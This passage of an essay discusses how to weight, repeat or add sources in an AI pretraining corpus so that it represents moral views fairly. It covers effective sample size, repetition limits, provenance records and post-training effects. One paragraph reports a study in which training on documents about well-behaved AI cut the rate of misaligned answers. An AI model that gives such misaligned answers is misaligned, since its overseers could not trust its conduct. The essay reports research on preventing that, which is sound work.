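The invented example about elderly parents has 348 separate origins once copies and machine-written pages are reduced to their sources. Suppose these origins come from two groups, with the language model counted in group A for simplicity.

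| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 240 | 108 |
| Sources that say "no" | 95 | 10 |
| Share of sources | 69% | 31% |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Weight of each source | 0.58 | 1.93 |

Weighting lowers the share for "no" from 30% to 21%, because group B is larger than it looks in the corpus and mostly says "yes". The cost is that the result now depends more heavily on 108 sources. If the sources are independent, a standard formula gives the effective number after weighting:

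(sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

The effective number of sources here is 348²/484, or about 250, so the weighted result is as precise as an unweighted one from 250 sources. This loss of precision is modest, and it almost disappears if the sources are already dependent. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two sources' errors, the effective number is about 19 both before and after weighting.

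Reweighting sharply reduces the effective number of sources when a large group has few writers. If five of the 348 sources came from a group with 30% of the population, the effective number would fall to about 51, even if the sources were uncorrelated. Each of those five writers would determine 6% of the result.

A group with no sources can't receive a weight, because the calculation would divide by zero. Analysts often merge such a group with a similar one, whose sources then represent both. Suppose a third group, with no internet access, makes up 20% of the population, and groups A and B keep their relative sizes within the other 80%. Without an assumption about the third group, analysts can say only that the share for "no" lies between 17% and 37%.

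Weighting also depends on each group's writers being typical of the group. Suppose 40% of group B would say "no", but its online writers are mostly devout people who say "yes". If group A's writers are typical, the true overall share for "no" is 40%. The unweighted figure of 30% is then about ten points too low and the weighted figure about 18 points too low, because weighting gives more influence to the least typical writers. The Facebook survey that badly overestimated vaccination was already weighted by age and gender.

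Dividing people into finer groups can help, but soon leaves some groups with no sources. Fifty countries, ten religions, five age bands and four levels of schooling make 10,000 groups, far more than the 348 sources. An analyst would also have to know which group each author belongs to. Guessing from a web address or dialect would often put emigrants and people who write in a second language in the wrong group.

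Population weights have no special value for finding out which answer is right, because a large group may hold no more independent judgments than a small one.

### The cost of repeating scarce text

Giving a source a weight above one in training usually means that the model is trained on the same text again, whereas a survey weight is only a number in a calculation. The software that Soldaini and colleagues built for Dolma applies such weights by reading the same files more than once.

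The number of repeats follows from three quantities:

repeats = share of training × total training tokens / unique tokens available

Suppose a language has 100 million tokens of usable text and a model trains on a trillion tokens in all. Raising that language to 1% of training would mean training on every page 100 times. Older writing would also have to be repeated. Project Gutenberg's books supplied 6 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, about 0.2%. Raising them to 5% of a training run that long would mean training on each book about 25 times.

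In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs to measure how much repetition of scarce data is useful. In the main experiments they mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English, and they checked the results with French and Swahili. Performance on unseen text in the scarce language improved with repetition at first and then got worse. The best number of repeats reached 15–20, compared with the usual rule of about four for training on a single repeated collection. The fresh English text apparently makes the model start memorising the German later.

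For the language with 100 million tokens, 15–20 repeats would allow a share of only 0.15–0.2% in a trillion-token run. Repeats also lose value before they do harm. Sedova and colleagues estimate that r readings of a text are worth about as much as this many readings of fresh text:

1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))

The constant k sets how quickly repeated readings lose value. If k were 10, then 20 readings would be worth about 9.5 readings of fresh text, and 100 readings would be worth only 11.

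Chudnovsky and colleagues' results on repetition are less encouraging. In their experiments, the most harmful number of repeats typically raised the loss on unseen text by about 3%. That number of repeats nearly halved with each doubling of model size. Extrapolating their formula to a model with 8 billion parameters gives about 7 repeats, which is within the range that helped with scarce languages. But all their models were far smaller than that, and they caution against treating the formula as an exact prediction for very large models. Both results can also be true, because the scarce-language study measured performance in the scarce language, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured it on general text. Repetition may therefore improve a model's Swahili while making its English slightly worse.

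Loosening a quality filter to include more pages seems better than repeating a smaller set more often. Sedova and colleagues compared a filter's top 1% of pages with a larger set from its top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.33 with the larger set and 2.80 with the smaller one. For moral text, a looser filter also brings in more writers, whereas repeating the same pages adds no new views.

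None of these experiments measured moral answers, and a model could get better at predicting a language without learning its speakers' values. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) estimates that adding a second language can help as much as having 2–3 times more unique text in the scarce language when measured by prediction, and 2–13 times more when measured by test tasks. If much of a model's ability in another language comes from English pages, some of its moral reasoning in that language may too. And if most of a language's text is scripture, raising that language's share of the training data mainly repeats the scripture.

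### Adding books and commissioned writing

Adding text can bring in people whose writing is missing from the corpus, which reweighting can't do. Digitised books are the largest ready source. Harvard's collection of about 242 billion tokens could make up nearly 5% of a five-trillion-token training run without any repetition. Each volume comes with a library record, so researchers can group editions of the same work and count authors instead of pages. These records don't show what an author had read, however, so authors counted separately may still have drawn on the same sources. Hundreds of writers of nineteenth-century sermons, for example, may have trained at a few seminaries.

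Openly licensed collections solve a legal problem more than a representational one. The Common Pile, which a group led by the research organisation EleutherAI released in 2025, holds eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Common Corpus, described the same year, has about two trillion tokens. Both draw heavily on material such as government documents, scientific papers, old books and computer code. Few people openly license their accounts of family quarrels, so these collections may contain less everyday moral judgment than a web crawl. Their documentation makes the origin of each part much easier to check, but someone still has to trace copies of the text, since open licences permit copying.

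Commissioned writing can include people who never publish anything. A researcher could choose adults at random, visit those without internet access, and record everyone's answers in their own language. The researcher could also ask for details that web pages don't provide, such as who taught them their view and whether they changed it after discussing it with someone. Commissioned writing is the only one of these sources that can record dependence directly, though people may not remember where a conviction came from.

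Payment and the wording of a request can influence what people write, and some people will have a chatbot write for them. In a 2023 study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on an online platform had used a language model for a summarising task. Interviews would reduce chatbot use but cost more.

Commissioned text would also be tiny compared with a web corpus. If 10,000 people each wrote 1,000 words, they would produce about 13 million tokens. Even if a model trained on these tokens 20 times, they would make up only about 0.005% of a five-trillion-token run. Developers would probably get more use from such a sample by comparing it with the corpus to see which groups and views are missing.

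### What a record of origin reveals

Islamic scholars have worked for centuries with moral text that carries a record of its origin. A hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did, normally comes with a list of the people who passed it on. These lists can contain mistakes or inventions, so some historians check them against the wording of the reports. If versions attributed to the same transmitter also share distinctive variations, the claimed route is more credible. When many routes pass through a single person, they can't count as independent evidence for anything earlier than that person.

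Records for web text are usually much poorer, and each kind reveals a different part of the dependence between passages.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and crawl date | Repeated crawls of a page, pages on the same site | The author, and common ownership of several sites |
| Library catalogue entry | Editions of a work, books by the same author | What the author read or learned from others |
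| Licence and attribution | Adaptations that credit an original | Borrowing without credit |
| A wiki's revision history | Which account added a sentence | Where that person found the claim |
| A commissioned writer's answers | Upbringing, reading and use of a chatbot | Influences the writer has forgotten or conceals |

A useful provenance record would stay attached to each passage through filtering and deduplication. When software removes 99 copies of an essay, it could keep their addresses and dates with the remaining copy. Anyone using the corpus later could then count the essay as one source or estimate how many people reposted it. Without those details, they could only count it once. Publishing the full record could harm people by linking their names to moral confessions. A code that identifies the same author across pages without naming them would be enough for counting sources.

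The European Union's AI Act requires less than this. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe other categories of data, including AI-generated text. For text they crawled themselves, they list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

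These summaries can show that two models trained on the same public crawl, which is a reason not to treat their agreement as independent. A reader who knows who owns which newspapers could also spot sites that share an owner. But the summaries don't cover individual passages, and many personal sites will fall outside the top 10% of domains. The summaries also don't have to include how often the model was trained on each page. A summary could therefore be complete and accurate without showing whether 400 passages came from 400 people or four.

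A model given origin labels may not use them well. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials to see whether they changed their answers more in response to reliable sources. The models did little better than chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at recognising true claims but no better at recognising reliable sources. For now, records of origin are probably more useful to the people who count sources and set weights than to the models.

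### Whose views the corpus should represent

All of these repairs need a target. The group weights above are based on the assumption that every living adult should count equally, which is natural if a model is meant to describe what people think now. It also suits the view that people who will live with a technology should have an equal say in it. But it leaves out children and everyone not yet born.

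G. K. Chesterton called tradition the "democracy of the dead", and one could count the views of past people as well as living ones. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have been born, so the living would have only about 7% of the votes. Almost none of the dead left any writing, and those who did were seldom slaves or servants. A corpus meant to represent the dead would mostly represent those who had power over the others. Past writing seems more valuable as a source of arguments and experience than as a set of votes.

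Another possibility is to give more weight to the people a question affects. Elderly parents and their children have more at stake in filial duty than a childless man whose parents died long ago, and they usually know more about it. They also have more reason to favour answers that suit them. These weights would change from one question to the next, whereas a training mixture has one set of proportions for every question. Some of those affected, such as farm animals, can't write, so somebody else would have to speak for them.

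If the aim is to find the right answer, careful reasoners seem a better target than the whole population. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed selecting competent moral judges by traits such as knowledge, sympathy and willingness to reconsider, without first checking whether they accept particular principles. Without that restriction, developers could label people careful merely for agreeing with them. But web pages rarely show whether an author reconsidered anything, and polished prose is a poor proxy for careful reasoning. Existing quality filters favour text from wealthy and educated areas, without any evidence that people there make better moral judgements.

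Leaving the corpus unchanged is still a choice of weights, because the existing proportions give the most influence to people who publish a lot on sites the crawler visits and whose text passes the filters. Hardly anyone would propose that as a target if they were starting from scratch. A developer could keep several sets of weights for the same documents, one for describing current opinion and another for finding arguments, but would still have to decide which one to use in training.

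### Whether later tuning keeps the repairs

Post-training could undo the effects of a carefully chosen mixture of sources, since developers use it to change how a model answers. The evidence so far is mixed. Tuning rearranged the moral structures from pretraining, but Santurkar and colleagues found that it also moved models towards the views of liberal, wealthier and more educated Americans. A model trained on a repaired corpus might therefore be familiar with more moral views but not express them.

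The closest controlled experiment is on a different subject, text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of this text. Adding more documents in which AI systems behaved well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences between models but didn't remove them. The effects of changing a corpus can therefore survive post-training, but the experiment doesn't show that the effects of changing the balance between communities would, because the added documents were synthetic and all pushed in one direction.

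Developers can also draw on public views during tuning. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then tuned a model to follow the resulting principles. It showed less social bias than a model tuned on the company's own principles, but the two had similar political leanings on a test based on opinion polls. Deliberately choosing 1,000 people is much easier than deliberately choosing among billions of pages. But the participants' principles were general, so the model still had to interpret them using what it had learned from the corpus.

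A direct test would be to train two models on the same documents, one with the usual mixture and one with group weights, and tune both the same way. Researchers would then compare the models' moral answers, before and after tuning, with those of a random sample of people from each group. They would need to compare reasons as well as verdicts, because both models could say that children should support their parents while only one could explain why a farmer in Niger might think so.
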